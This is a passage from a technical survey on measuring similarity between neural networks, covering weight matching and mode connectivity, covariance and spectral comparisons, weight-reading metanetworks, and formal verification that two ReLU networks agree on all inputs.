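Ito and colleagues also estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at each of the two networks, which should work if the networks are close. For ResNet20, the estimate was 7.5, while the actual barrier was 0.167.

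One explanation for the low barriers after weight matching comes from splitting each weight matrix into singular directions. Reordering units cannot change a matrix's singular values, but these were already almost the same across ten training runs. The directions did differ, and weight matching mainly aligned those with the largest singular values. Since the activations entering a hidden layer lie mostly along these leading directions, aligning them makes the layers' outputs much more similar.

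Suppose two weight matrices each have one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. They share the leading direction, and the rest of one matrix is orthogonal to the rest of the other. The cosine between them is only 0.5, and the distance between them is as large as the norm of either. Yet their outputs are identical for inputs along the leading direction, though they differ for inputs along any of the other directions.

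The alignment was modest even in the leading directions. On a scale where 1 means that all the compared directions coincide, it was at most about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20. The direct search found an order of the units that gave barriers just as low, even though the alignment was below 0.04 for both architectures and the distance between the two networks' weights had not fallen at all.

A third network helps tell these cases apart. Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C to A, then measured the barrier between B and C, which they had not matched to each other. This barrier was lower after weight matching than after the direct search. Weight matching therefore seems to find some structure that all three networks share, which is what the strong form of the conjecture requires.

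### Low barriers without matching

Later work further weakens the link between barriers and similarity. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged separately trained networks without matching their units. As they widened the networks, the average became almost as accurate as the originals. For a ResNet20 of 32 times the normal width, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and by 5.1 with it, though the results varied a lot between runs. Matching did help on MNIST. Randomly permuting the units before averaging did little harm.

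These barriers are measured in accuracy. Ito and colleagues multiplied the averaged network's outputs by a constant to bring the loss barrier close to zero as well. This scaling changes the network's confidence but not its answers.

Their explanation involves almost the opposite of similar weights. Let a and b be the two networks' activations after the first layer. To a good approximation, the averaged network's activations are (a + b)/2. Its second layer multiplies these by the average of the two weight matrices, which gives

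¼(A₂a + B₂b + A₂b + B₂a)

If each network's weights produce almost zero output from the other network's activations, the last two terms disappear. The averaged network then computes both networks separately, and its output is a scaled-down sum of theirs. This held well in very wide networks, where the averaged network's outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as those of an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their answers. The result depended on the weight matrices having few large singular values, and it no longer held when weaker weight decay made the singular values more even.

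So a near-zero barrier can occur because two networks have matching weights in the directions that matter, or because they hardly interact. Neither case implies that they compute the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different portions of CIFAR-100, one mostly on examples of the first fifty classes and the other mostly on examples of the rest. This gave the networks different strengths, but after weight matching, an average of the two had a lower test loss over all the classes combined than either original.

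A barrier can also be exactly zero when the functions differ greatly. The unit ReLU(x − 3) from the first section, with an outgoing weight of 10, outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0.5 and 2. If we add the same unit to the original network with an outgoing weight of zero, only that weight changes along the straight line between the two networks. The loss on those inputs therefore stays constant along the line, although the functions differ for every x above 3.

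### Rotating transformers into alignment

Permutations leave out much of the freedom in a transformer. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, report that earlier attempts to match transformers, by optimal transport or by correlations between activations, reduced barriers but did not remove them. Their method uses a different kind of map for each part of the network:

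- For the residual stream, one rotation or reflection O applies throughout the network. They find it by Procrustes alignment, using the weights that read from or write to the stream in place of activations.
- For attention heads, they compare the query–key product and the value–output product, in which the invertible matrices cancel. A linear assignment problem then pairs the heads.
- For the feed-forward layers, they pair the units as in Git Re-Basin, after applying O.

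This form of weight matching needs no data. They also tried learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts all the maps by gradient descent to lower the training loss of networks near the midpoint. Every adjusted map is still an exact symmetry, so network B's function does not change.

They tested both on small six-layer models: image transformers, and GPT-2-type language models trained on books.

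| Method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The numbers are loss barriers on test data. The last two rows differ only in whether the residual stream could rotate, so the rotation accounts for the rest of the reduction.

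Learned matching might lower the barrier without making the weights alike, as the direct search did with permutations, because it optimises almost the same quantity that the barrier measures and a rotation of a 256-dimensional stream has 32,640 free parameters. There is some evidence against this. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left the pairings of heads and units essentially unchanged and mostly altered the rotation, usually by angles of less than 45 degrees. They describe these adjustments as minor and think that better ways of finding the rotation from weights alone could close much of the gap.

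Researchers have also matched image transformers whose residual streams had 256 and 512 dimensions. A rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can embed the smaller stream in the larger one without changing the function the network computes. When they interpolated between the matched weights, the loss still rose near the smaller model, though part of the path near the larger one had no barrier.

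These models are tiny by current standards, and a barrier of 0.41 remains for language, so it is unclear whether larger models would connect. Newer designs also add symmetries. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, and the order of those subnetworks is arbitrary too. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes the symmetries of transformers and mixture-of-experts models as relatively underexplored.

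### What a large remaining distance can mean

If the distance after matching is exactly zero, the two networks compute the same function, and nobody has to test them on any data. A large distance has several possible explanations:

- The networks may compute different functions.
- The search may have failed. In the example with two identity matrices, the algorithm stopped at a distance ten times larger than the best one.
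- The search may have omitted a symmetry. Git Re-Basin does not rescale ReLU units, and no reordering can move a feature from one layer to another, as the counterexample with the square would require.
- The weights may differ mainly in directions that the data hardly uses, as in Ito and colleagues' networks.

A simple check for failed searches is to shuffle a network's units at random and see whether the algorithm can restore the original order. In a handful of such tests, Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm recovered the exact order in three or four rounds, so it is useful for detecting reordered copies. These results are much weaker evidence that it works on separately trained networks, whose units don't all have exact matches. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a good permutation doesn't prove that none exists, and that the conjecture is practically impossible to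 disprove for networks of realistic width.

Singular values can sometimes settle the matter. Since reordering cannot change them, the squared distance between two weight matrices can never fall below

Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ′)²

where sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the two matrices' singular values in decreasing order. If this sum is large, no permutation of any kind will bring the matrices together, and a longer search would be pointless. But in the networks that Ito and colleagues trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were almost identical. The bound was therefore close to zero even though the best permutations they found left the weights far apart.

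## Comparing statistics of the weights

Matching units one-to-one fails for any unit that has no counterpart in the other network. We can avoid this problem by treating the units in a layer as a population and comparing the statistics of the two networks' populations.

The most widely useful statistic is the covariance of the weights. In its simplest form, for a layer with N units whose incoming weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

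C = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

C is a square matrix with one row and one column per incoming value. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the units' weights along that direction. Reordering the units doesn't change C because C is a sum over them.

Suppose a layer in one network has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same layer in another has units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No unit has an exact counterpart, and the best pairing of units gives a cosine of only 0.6 between the two lists of weights. But both covariances are half the identity matrix, so the two layers are identical when compared as populations by covariance.

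For the first layer, C is the same as the first of Wang and colleagues' chains, apart from the division by N. In deeper layers, the incoming values are the outputs of hidden units, which differ between networks. One can use activations to find how the two networks' incoming values correspond, instead of multiplying weight matrices as Wang and colleagues did.

### Aligning layers and comparing their covariances

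Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, used this approach on VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. A convolutional layer mixes information between neighbouring pixels and between channels, the separate maps that its units produce. Guth and Ménard handled the two kinds of mixing separately.

The spatial part needs no alignment, because the top left corner of a filter is the same position in every network. From the second layer on, the filters' covariances had the same leading eigenvectors at every depth and differed mainly in their eigenvalues. The eigenvectors also showed the same patterns for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The patterns also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels.

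Guth and Ménard then built a simplified VGG whose fixed spatial filters were the first five of these eigenvectors and their negatives. Training could change only how the network mixed its channels, but the network kept most of its accuracy. This left the channel weights as the main thing to compare.

To compare them, they first fed the same images to both networks. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations that enter a given layer in each. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection A for which φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x). A unit in the second network with weights w′ then responds with

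w′ · φ′(x) ≈ w′ · Aφ(x) = (Aᵀw′) · φ(x)

so it behaves like a unit in the first network with weights Aᵀw′. Applying Aᵀ to every unit's weights puts both layers in the same coordinates, and the second covariance C′ becomes AᵀC′A.

The next problem is sampling noise. A layer often has about as many units as incoming values, or fewer, which is too few to estimate a covariance well. Guth and Ménard corrected for this by shrinking the eigenvalues. They scaled the weights so that the random starting weights had a variance of 1, and let γ be the number of incoming channels divided by the number of outgoing ones. Each eigenvalue λ above (1 + √γ)² becomes

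(λ − 1 − γ)/2 + √( ((λ + 1 − γ)/2)² − λ )

and all the others become zero. For example, suppose γ = 1 and the weights are still random. Their true variance is 1 in every direction, but the measured eigenvalues of a large layer range from about 0 to 4. The formula therefore discards everything up to 4. It turns an eigenvalue of 4.5 into 2, which is the estimated variance that training added to the random background.

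With C₁ and C₂ as the aligned and shrunk covariances, the comparison is a cosine derived from the Bures–Wasserstein distance:

cos θ = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖_* / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂)

Here ‖·‖_* is again the sum of the singular values, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variance. The underlying distance measures how far the weights of a Gaussian population with covariance C₁ must move to give it covariance C₂.

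This cosine can be high even for layers with little in common. If C₁ = diag(4, 1) and C₂ = diag(1, 4), the direction with the most variance in one has the least in the other, but the cosine is still 0.8. A random rotation of C₁ would do better, with an average of about 0.9. Guth and Ménard therefore rescaled the result:

S = (cos θ − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the cosine between C₁ and a randomly rotated copy of itself. The ceiling is the cosine between C₁ and an estimate of the learned covariance from a random sample. The sample contains as many weight vectors as the layer has units, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance C₁ plus the starting noise. A score of 0 means the layers are no more similar than chance, and a score of 1 means they are as similar as two samples from the same population. Both limits come from C₁ alone, so swapping the two networks can change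 the score.

### What VGG networks share

Guth and Ménard compared simplified VGG networks trained on 32-by-32-pixel images. Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting points had very similar leading eigenvectors, which provided a baseline for the other comparisons. Networks trained on different sets of images were also similar over many layers, even when the sets were ImageNet subsets with no classes in common. The similarity decreased with depth, as expected if later layers are more specific to the task.

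The labels mattered much more. The similarity between a network trained on the true ImageNet labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2, but networks trained on two different sets of random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. So the measure detects more than a shared architecture and shared training images. The training schedule may account for part of the gap, because the networks with random labels trained four times as long.

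The method mixes the two approaches to comparison, taking the covariances from the weights and the rotation from activations on chosen images. If those images produce no activity in some direction, they can't determine how A should act on it. The weights and activations also aren't fully independent. Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weights by a combination of the activations that entered its layer, and these networks had no weight decay, so networks with similar activations tend to learn weights in similar directions.

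The method also shares a weakness with activation measures, since a rotation cannot undo the rescaling of individual units. Networks A and B from the two-layer linear example both return their input unchanged, but A's first-layer covariance is proportional to the identity and B's to diag(100, 0.01). The cosine between the two covariances is 0.71 before any shrinking or normalising.

Conversely, networks with identical covariances can compute different functions. Reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights doesn't change wwᵀ, so negating a network's output layer changes its function but none of its covariances. Guth and Ménard cite earlier work showing that a network whose weights are drawn at random with the right covariances can perform about as well as the original. This is good evidence that covariances contain much of what matters for a task, but networks can perform similarly without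 computing the same function.

### The claim of a universal subspace

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks of the same architecture tend to converge, layer by layer, to a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights, task or training data. Their evidence comes from over 1,200 models, most of them downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

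For each layer, they stacked the weights of all the models, subtracted an average and found the principal directions. They kept the leading ones, projected each model's weights onto them, and tested the resulting model. The table gives results for the stricter version of the test, in which they left the target model out when finding the directions.

| Models | Number | Training | Original score | Score after projection |
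|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | All for one base model | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Fine-tuned | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 classifiers | 9 | From scratch | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned | 3.208 | 3.204 |

The adapters are LoRAs, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix of the base model. They are scored with Rouge-L, which measures how much generated text overlaps with a reference answer. StyleGAN2 is scored with the Inception Score, which measures the quality and variety of images. Only 16 directions per layer were kept for the vision transformers.

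Kaushik and colleagues used two main controls. The first was a reference curve for the variance if every model used its own independent directions, and the real models' variance was far more concentrated. For the second, they rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the directions left after removing the leading ones, and performance was much worse. The second result is to be expected with almost any data, because the leading principal components contain the most variance by construction. Neither control shows whether the models converged on the same directions or inherited them from a common ancestor.

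Most of the models probably have a common ancestor. Kaushik and colleagues describe the vision transformers as trained with varying initialisations, but they list them as fine-tuned versions of vit-base-patch16-224, a standard pretrained model. Many of the GPT-2 models come from a single Hugging Face account.

The way they subtract the average makes this worse. The basic form of their algorithm subtracts one average row from every row of every matrix, which does not remove a starting matrix that all the models share. Given 500 exact copies of one matrix, it would find the principal directions of that matrix and show that all 500 models share them. Subtracting the average matrix instead would leave nothing, which is correct because the models have learned nothing different. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the average row departs from their theory, in which the shared starting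 weights cancel.

The adapters largely avoid this objection because they store only the change to the base model. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine unseen tasks, the score rose from 55.8 with directions from 50 other adapters to 72.3 with directions from 450. If every task changed the weights in unrelated directions, adapters for other tasks would help little, so this is reasonable evidence that adapters for one base model share structure. However, the analysis used the two matrices stored in each adapter, and many other pairs have the same product. Kaushik and colleagues note that analyzing the product would be sounder.

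Networks trained from scratch are the real test of convergence. The nine ResNet-50 classifiers were trained on very different images, including faces, house numbers and medical scans. Average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.4% when the rebuilt networks used enough directions to account for 90% of the variance, instead of the 80% used for the table. But the directions are patterns within a single spatial kernel. A 3-by-3 kernel has nine weights, so the space has nine dimensions, and the rebuilt network still has separate coefficients for every pair of channels. A 1-by-1 kernel is a single number, so there is nothing to compress. The experiment therefore supports Guth and Ménard's finding about spatial filters but provides little evidence about how the channels mix. The StyleGAN2 test also used spatial kernels, and it replaced only nine of 13 layers.

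Spatial kernels are the easy case because reordering the channels changes the order of the kernels but not the patterns inside them. In a transformer or a fully connected network, reordering the hidden units changes the directions. If the next layer depends mostly on the first hidden unit in one network and on the second in an equivalent copy, the two main directions are perpendicular. The algorithm assumes the weights are already aligned, but Kaushik and colleagues describe aligning only the shapes of the matrices, not the units.

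They tested 20 fully connected networks trained from scratch, each of which generates one three-dimensional shape. After projection, the average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large variation between networks. They kept enough directions to account for 95% of the variance, which ensures that the weights stay close to the originals however many directions that takes, so a good reconstruction is not in itself evidence of a small shared subspace.

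Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate a shared subspace more accurately as the number of tasks grows, but they state that this does not prove that a small one exists. They leave experiments that isolate each factor to future work. *Position* (2026), which argues that generative models should learn to produce network weights, calls the evidence for shared subspaces preliminary but suggests it could help explain why transfer learning works. A convincing test would be to train many transformers from different random starting points, align their units, and compare the result with a suitable random baseline.

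Even if the claim is right, belonging to the same subspace is a weak form of similarity. A classifier for cats and dogs and one for brain tumours can be built from the same 16 directions in each layer, with different coefficients for every direction.

### Singular values without directions

Comparing only the singular values of each weight matrix, known as its spectrum, avoids the need for alignment. If Q and R are rotations, QWR has the same singular values as W. Reordering units is a special case, so it can't change the spectrum, but rescaling a ReLU unit usually changes it.

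Comparing only singular values discards all information about directions. The matrices diag(2, 1), diag(1, 2) and diag(−2, −1) have the same singular values but compute different functions. Every orthogonal matrix has singular values of 1, so the comparison can't distinguish one rotation from another.

Spectra are more useful for describing what sort of solution a network has reached. Guth and Ménard summarised each layer by its effective rank,

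(λ₁ + 2λ₂ + 3λ₃ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

where the λs are the shrunk eigenvalues in decreasing order. It is low when a few directions contain most of the learned variance. The effective rank rose with depth, and it was higher for datasets with more classes or more varied images.

Another common summary is the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW. Earlier studies found that this exponent correlates with how well a network generalises. Kaushik and colleagues used it to judge whether their models were trained well enough to analyse, but noted that it does not directly measure whether the models' subspaces align. Researchers also use spectra to check whether one model descends from another.

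### Networks that read weights

Covariances and spectra are summaries that researchers choose in advance, whereas a metanetwork learns its own summary. It is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and internally converts them into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One can then compare two networks by the distance between their embeddings.

*On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (Yeom and Lee, 2025) traces the idea to the finding that simple statistics of a network's weights contain information about how well it generalises. Later researchers designed metanetworks around the symmetries of weights. Without this design, a metanetwork would have to learn, from examples, that reordering a network's hidden units does not change its output.

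Graph metanetworks solve this by treating the input network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. At every step, each node combines information from its neighbours along the edges, regardless of their order, and updates its values. The same rule applies at every hidden node, so renumbering the hidden units only renumbers their values. The input network's output nodes keep their places, and an embedding computed from them stays the same. Because a graph can have any shape, one metanetwork can process different architectures. A newer version, ScaleGMN, also handles rescaling and sign reversals.

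Researchers have trained metanetworks to predict properties of the input network, such as its accuracy or what it stores. Many experiments use implicit neural representations, small networks that each store one image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour. The metanetwork takes only the weights as input and predicts which object the image shows. Researchers can also train a metanetwork without labels, by having it compress the weights into an embedding from which a second network can recover the stored signal.

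If two networks differ only by a symmetry that the metanetwork respects, their embeddings are guaranteed to be identical. This is an advantage over comparing raw weights, and it requires no search for a matching order. For other pairs of networks, the meaning of the distance between embeddings depends on how the metanetwork was trained. A metanetwork trained only to recognise digits can give nearly the same embedding to two networks that store very different pictures of a 3, because its training doesn't penalise it for ignoring the difference.

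Changing the metanetwork's own starting weights also changes which networks appear close. Yeom and Lee trained ten copies of ScaleGMN from different random starting points to classify networks that stored MNIST digits. They used linear CKA to compare the copies' embeddings in pairs. Ordinary image classifiers trained on the digits themselves scored between 0.9 and 1, but the metanetworks scored considerably lower and did not become more alike during training. The metanetworks' accuracy did not vary correspondingly.

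The low scores mean that the copies placed the same input networks in different arrangements. CKA has weaknesses, but the copies' answers also differed. On networks that stored CIFAR-10 images, one copy was typically right and the other wrong for about 23% of examples, compared with 6% for pairs of ordinary classifiers. Yeom and Lee tested only this kind of task, and training on another kind might give more stable embeddings.

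A metanetwork can compare networks without running them on any inputs, but it needs a training set of networks. Its embeddings can miss a difference between networks if that difference never mattered in the training set.

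## Proving that two networks agree on all inputs

Weight statistics, embeddings and tests on sampled inputs can all miss a difference between two functions, so only a proof can rule one out. The strictest claim is that two networks give equal outputs on every possible input. Weaker claims are often more useful in practice, such as that the outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε everywhere in some region of inputs, or that two classifiers always assign the same class there.

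### Linear regions

We can prove that two ReLU networks agree on all inputs because their functions consist of linear pieces. Each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero, so all inputs with the same on/off pattern share one linear formula. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the first section has three linear pieces, with slopes 0, 1 and 0. Adding a unit that switches on at x = 3 creates a fourth.

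*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from two inputs, x and y, using two hidden layers of three units each. Six units could have 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur, and those seven produce three formulas: 0, −x and −y. An activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern. "Linear region" has six common definitions, some based on patterns and others only on the function the network computes.

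To compare two ReLU networks, we can run them side by side and subtract one output from the other. The result is itself a ReLU network, and the original two are equal exactly when it outputs zero everywhere. The difference is linear within each region, so checking one region is easy, but there can be very many regions. Two networks with one hidden layer of 32 units each together divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 2,081 regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 184 billion.

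### The complexity of deciding equivalence

For networks with one hidden layer, we can compare the networks without visiting the regions. Each unit's crease is a flat surface that runs through the whole input space, and only units with the same crease can cancel it. So we can group the units by crease and check whether the changes in slope cancel within each group. If they do, the difference between the networks is a single linear function, which we can test at a few points. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this case takes only polynomial time, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

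With two or more hidden layers, the creases can bend, and the shortcut fails. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, deciding whether two ReLU networks with rational weights agree on all inputs is coNP-complete. If the networks differ, the on/off pattern of one region where they differ is enough to confirm it quickly. But no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

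The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂", which is true only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The corresponding network computes

max(0, T(x) + 1/3 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂))

where T is zero when both inputs are 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. Each of the last two terms is a penalty for breaking one part of the formula. At (0, 1) neither penalty applies, so the output is 1/3. At the other three corners a penalty of 1 keeps the output at zero. In general, the network outputs zero everywhere except in small boxes around the assignments that make the formula true. Deciding whether it equals the zero network is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can ever be true. With 100 variables, a box is only about 0.02 wide and could surround any of 2¹⁰⁰ corners, much like a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

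The problem is hard even for simple networks. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers networks that take inputs of 0 or 1 and output only a sign. Deciding whether such a network always outputs zero is NP-hard even with three hidden units, because the weights can encode the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) relates the running time to the number of inputs, d. For networks with at least two hidden layers, it rules out any algorithm with running time ρ(d) · N^o(d), where N is the length of the network's description and ρ is any function. This assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logical puzzles take to solve. The exponent of N must therefore grow roughly in proportion to d in the worst case.

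*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance ε of each other on a common input space is also coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove the same for deciding whether two classifiers always choose the same class.

These are worst-case results, and typical networks could be easier to check. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that the hardness probably does not depend on specially chosen weights, since generic weights lie arbitrarily close to any others. It presents this argument as strong evidence rather than proof.

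### Differential verification

Verification tools avoid checking most of the regions by bounding the outputs for a whole box of inputs at once. Tools for single networks do this badly when comparing two. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, and a second network with the same weights rounded to whole numbers. The input x₁ ranges from 4 to 6, and x₂ from 1 to 5.

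Before its ReLU, the first hidden unit computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the rounded copy. The original's value ranges from −2.9 to 9.3, and the copy's from −2 to 10. If we know only these ranges, the copy's value minus the original's could be anything from −11.3 to 12.9. But both networks receive the same input, so the difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

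Differential verification keeps track of such differences throughout the network:

1. Choose a box of inputs and a tolerance ε. The difference between the two networks' inputs starts at zero.
2. At each weighted sum, update the difference. If h and h′ are the values of two corresponding units and w and w′ their outgoing weights, then w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h. The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight.
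3. At each ReLU, check whether the two units are on or off. If both are on throughout the box, the difference stays the same, and if both are off, it becomes zero. If either could be on or off, use a bound that covers every possibility. In the example, a difference between 0.5 and 1.1 becomes one between 0 and 1.1.
4. At the output, compare the bound with ε. If it is small enough, the proof is complete for this box.
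5. Otherwise, try some inputs from the box. If the outputs for one of them differ by too much, the networks are not equivalent to within ε.
6. If no such input turns up, divide the box and start again on each part.

Dividing the box helps because fewer units are uncertain in a smaller box. For instance, if x₂ is restricted to values between 1 and 3, the first hidden unit is always on in both networks, and step 3 loses nothing. To choose which input to divide, ReluDiff works backwards through the networks and estimates which input most influences the output difference.

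For the whole example, subtracting the two networks' output ranges gives a difference between −25.76 and 22.93. One pass of ReluDiff narrows this to between −0.53 and 6.81. Paulsen and colleagues also tested whether several tools could prove that a network equals itself. ReluDiff did so in less than a second, while ReluVal, a tool for single networks, timed out after several hours. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and recognising human activities, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and none of the other tools proved more than 413.

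### What current tools can prove

VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, follows the same steps with more precise bounds. It writes each unit's value as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms, each between −1 and 1. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, it replaces ReLU(x) with x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, where e is a new error term. Both networks and their difference share these terms, so errors that affect them in the same way can cancel later. The set of values that such an expression covers is called a zonotope.

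Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on pruned networks, some of which had been trained further. The aircraft networks come from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The table shows how many cases each tool settled, either by proving that the outputs stay within the tolerance or by finding a counterexample.

| Tool | Aircraft: proofs | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
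|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers, and NNEquiv is an earlier tool for equivalence. VeryDiff proved the most cases in both groups, but α,β-CROWN and NNEquiv found more counterexamples for the digit networks. Tracking the difference accounts for much of VeryDiff's success with digits. With it, the tool proved about 15 times as many cases as when it analysed the two networks separately.

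The proofs for digits cover only small regions, such as one image with slight changes to its pixels. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, and halving each input's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. VeryDiff is also not guaranteed to reach an answer, because it only divides the input ranges and never treats a unit's on and off cases separately.

Tracking the difference between two classifiers' outputs did not help to prove that they always choose the same class, because even a tiny difference can change which output is highest when the top two are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the second network to choose the same class as the first only when the first network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of δ puts the top output ahead of every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If no output differs by more than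 1 between the networks, that lead can shrink by at most 2, so the second network chooses the same class.

This property can hold over much larger regions. Teuber and colleagues tested it on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, using boxes that spanned set numbers of standard deviations of the inputs. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. But some of the guarantees were very weak. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the proofs cover only inputs that the first network classifies with near certainty.

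### Why the two networks should be close copies

Pruning and rounding leave every unit in its place and change most weights only a little, so the term (w′ − w)h in step 2 stays small and the bounds start out tight. Teuber and colleagues note that VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights differ more and as the errors from ReLUs add up over more layers.

A reordered copy of a network computes the same function, but proving this can be hard if the units are compared in their given order. In the two-unit network 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), swapping the units pairs ReLU(x) in one network with ReLU(−x) in the other. For inputs between −1 and 1, the difference between these units ranges from −1 to 1, as wide a range as if they were unrelated. Dividing the inputs at zero solves this small case, but a large network would need far too many divisions. Matching the units first is better, and it works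 well for exact copies.

Matching units helps less with networks from separate training runs, because their units often have no close counterparts. Such networks also rarely agree to within a small tolerance over a large region, so the claim to be proved may be false. Even a pruned copy of a network usually gives some different answers from the original. The tools are also limited to piecewise-linear feed-forward networks, and attention in transformers is not piecewise linear.

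### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers every input in its region, including any backdoor trigger that nobody thought to test, which a similarity score from a finite sample cannot do. But a proof does not measure partial similarity. Two networks that differ by more than ε on a single input get the same result as two that differ everywhere. One can look for the smallest tolerance that a tool can prove, but this measures only the largest difference in the region, and a loose bound can overestimate it.

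A proof that two networks have equal outputs also does not show how each network computes them. The two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built for points in a square process the two coordinates in opposite orders, but their outputs there are identical, so a verifier would count them as equivalent.

### A distance between activation regions

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposed a graded comparison of ReLU layers in April 2026. It uses the regions in which individual units are active, instead of the patterns of all the units together. For a single unit, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of the layer's inputs. The distance between two units is the Jaccard distance, 1 minus the volume where both are on divided by the volume where at least one is on. Calculating these volumes exactly is too costly with many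 inputs, whereas polynomial networks have a closed formula for likeness over all inputs. Kutomanov therefore estimates them:

1. Rescale each unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, as in the canonical forms described earlier.
2. Choose a sample of points and record, for each unit, the points at which it is on. This list of zeros and ones is the unit's activation signature. Leave out units that are always on or always off, and keep one unit from each group with identical signatures.
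3. Compress the signatures with MinHash. This method puts the sample points in a random order and notes the first one at which a unit is on, then repeats this with many other orders. The probability that two units have the same first point is 1 minus their Jaccard distance, so the share of mismatches estimates that distance.
4. Match the two layers' units one-to-one to minimise the total distance. The average over the matched pairs is the layer distance, from 0 for identical signatures to 1 for no overlap.

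Every step except the first depends on sampled inputs, and the first doesn't affect the result, because dividing by a positive number never changes whether a unit is on. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units, Kutomanov calculates that about two million points would be enough to estimate how often every unit is on, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence. But the estimate would hold only for the distribution the points were drawn from.

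Kutomanov ran a very small test, training two networks, each with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. With 16,000 sample points, the layer distance was 0.1696 using MinHash and 0.1560 using the full signatures. Kutomanov reads this as a relatively high similarity, but did not compare the result with untrained or unrelated networks to show what distance to expect by chance. The average also covers a wide spread, with MinHash distances for matched pairs ranging from 0.004 to 0.834.

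In deeper layers, reordering the previous layer's units can also change the distance if the sample points stay the same. One could avoid this by choosing inputs to the whole network and passing them through the earlier layers.

The metric does not establish that two networks compute the same function, despite the "functional" in its name. It ignores outgoing weights unless they are also the incoming weights of another layer that it compares. For example, if we negate a network's output weights, the distance between the old and new hidden layers is zero.

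## Tensor similarity: functional likeness computed from weights

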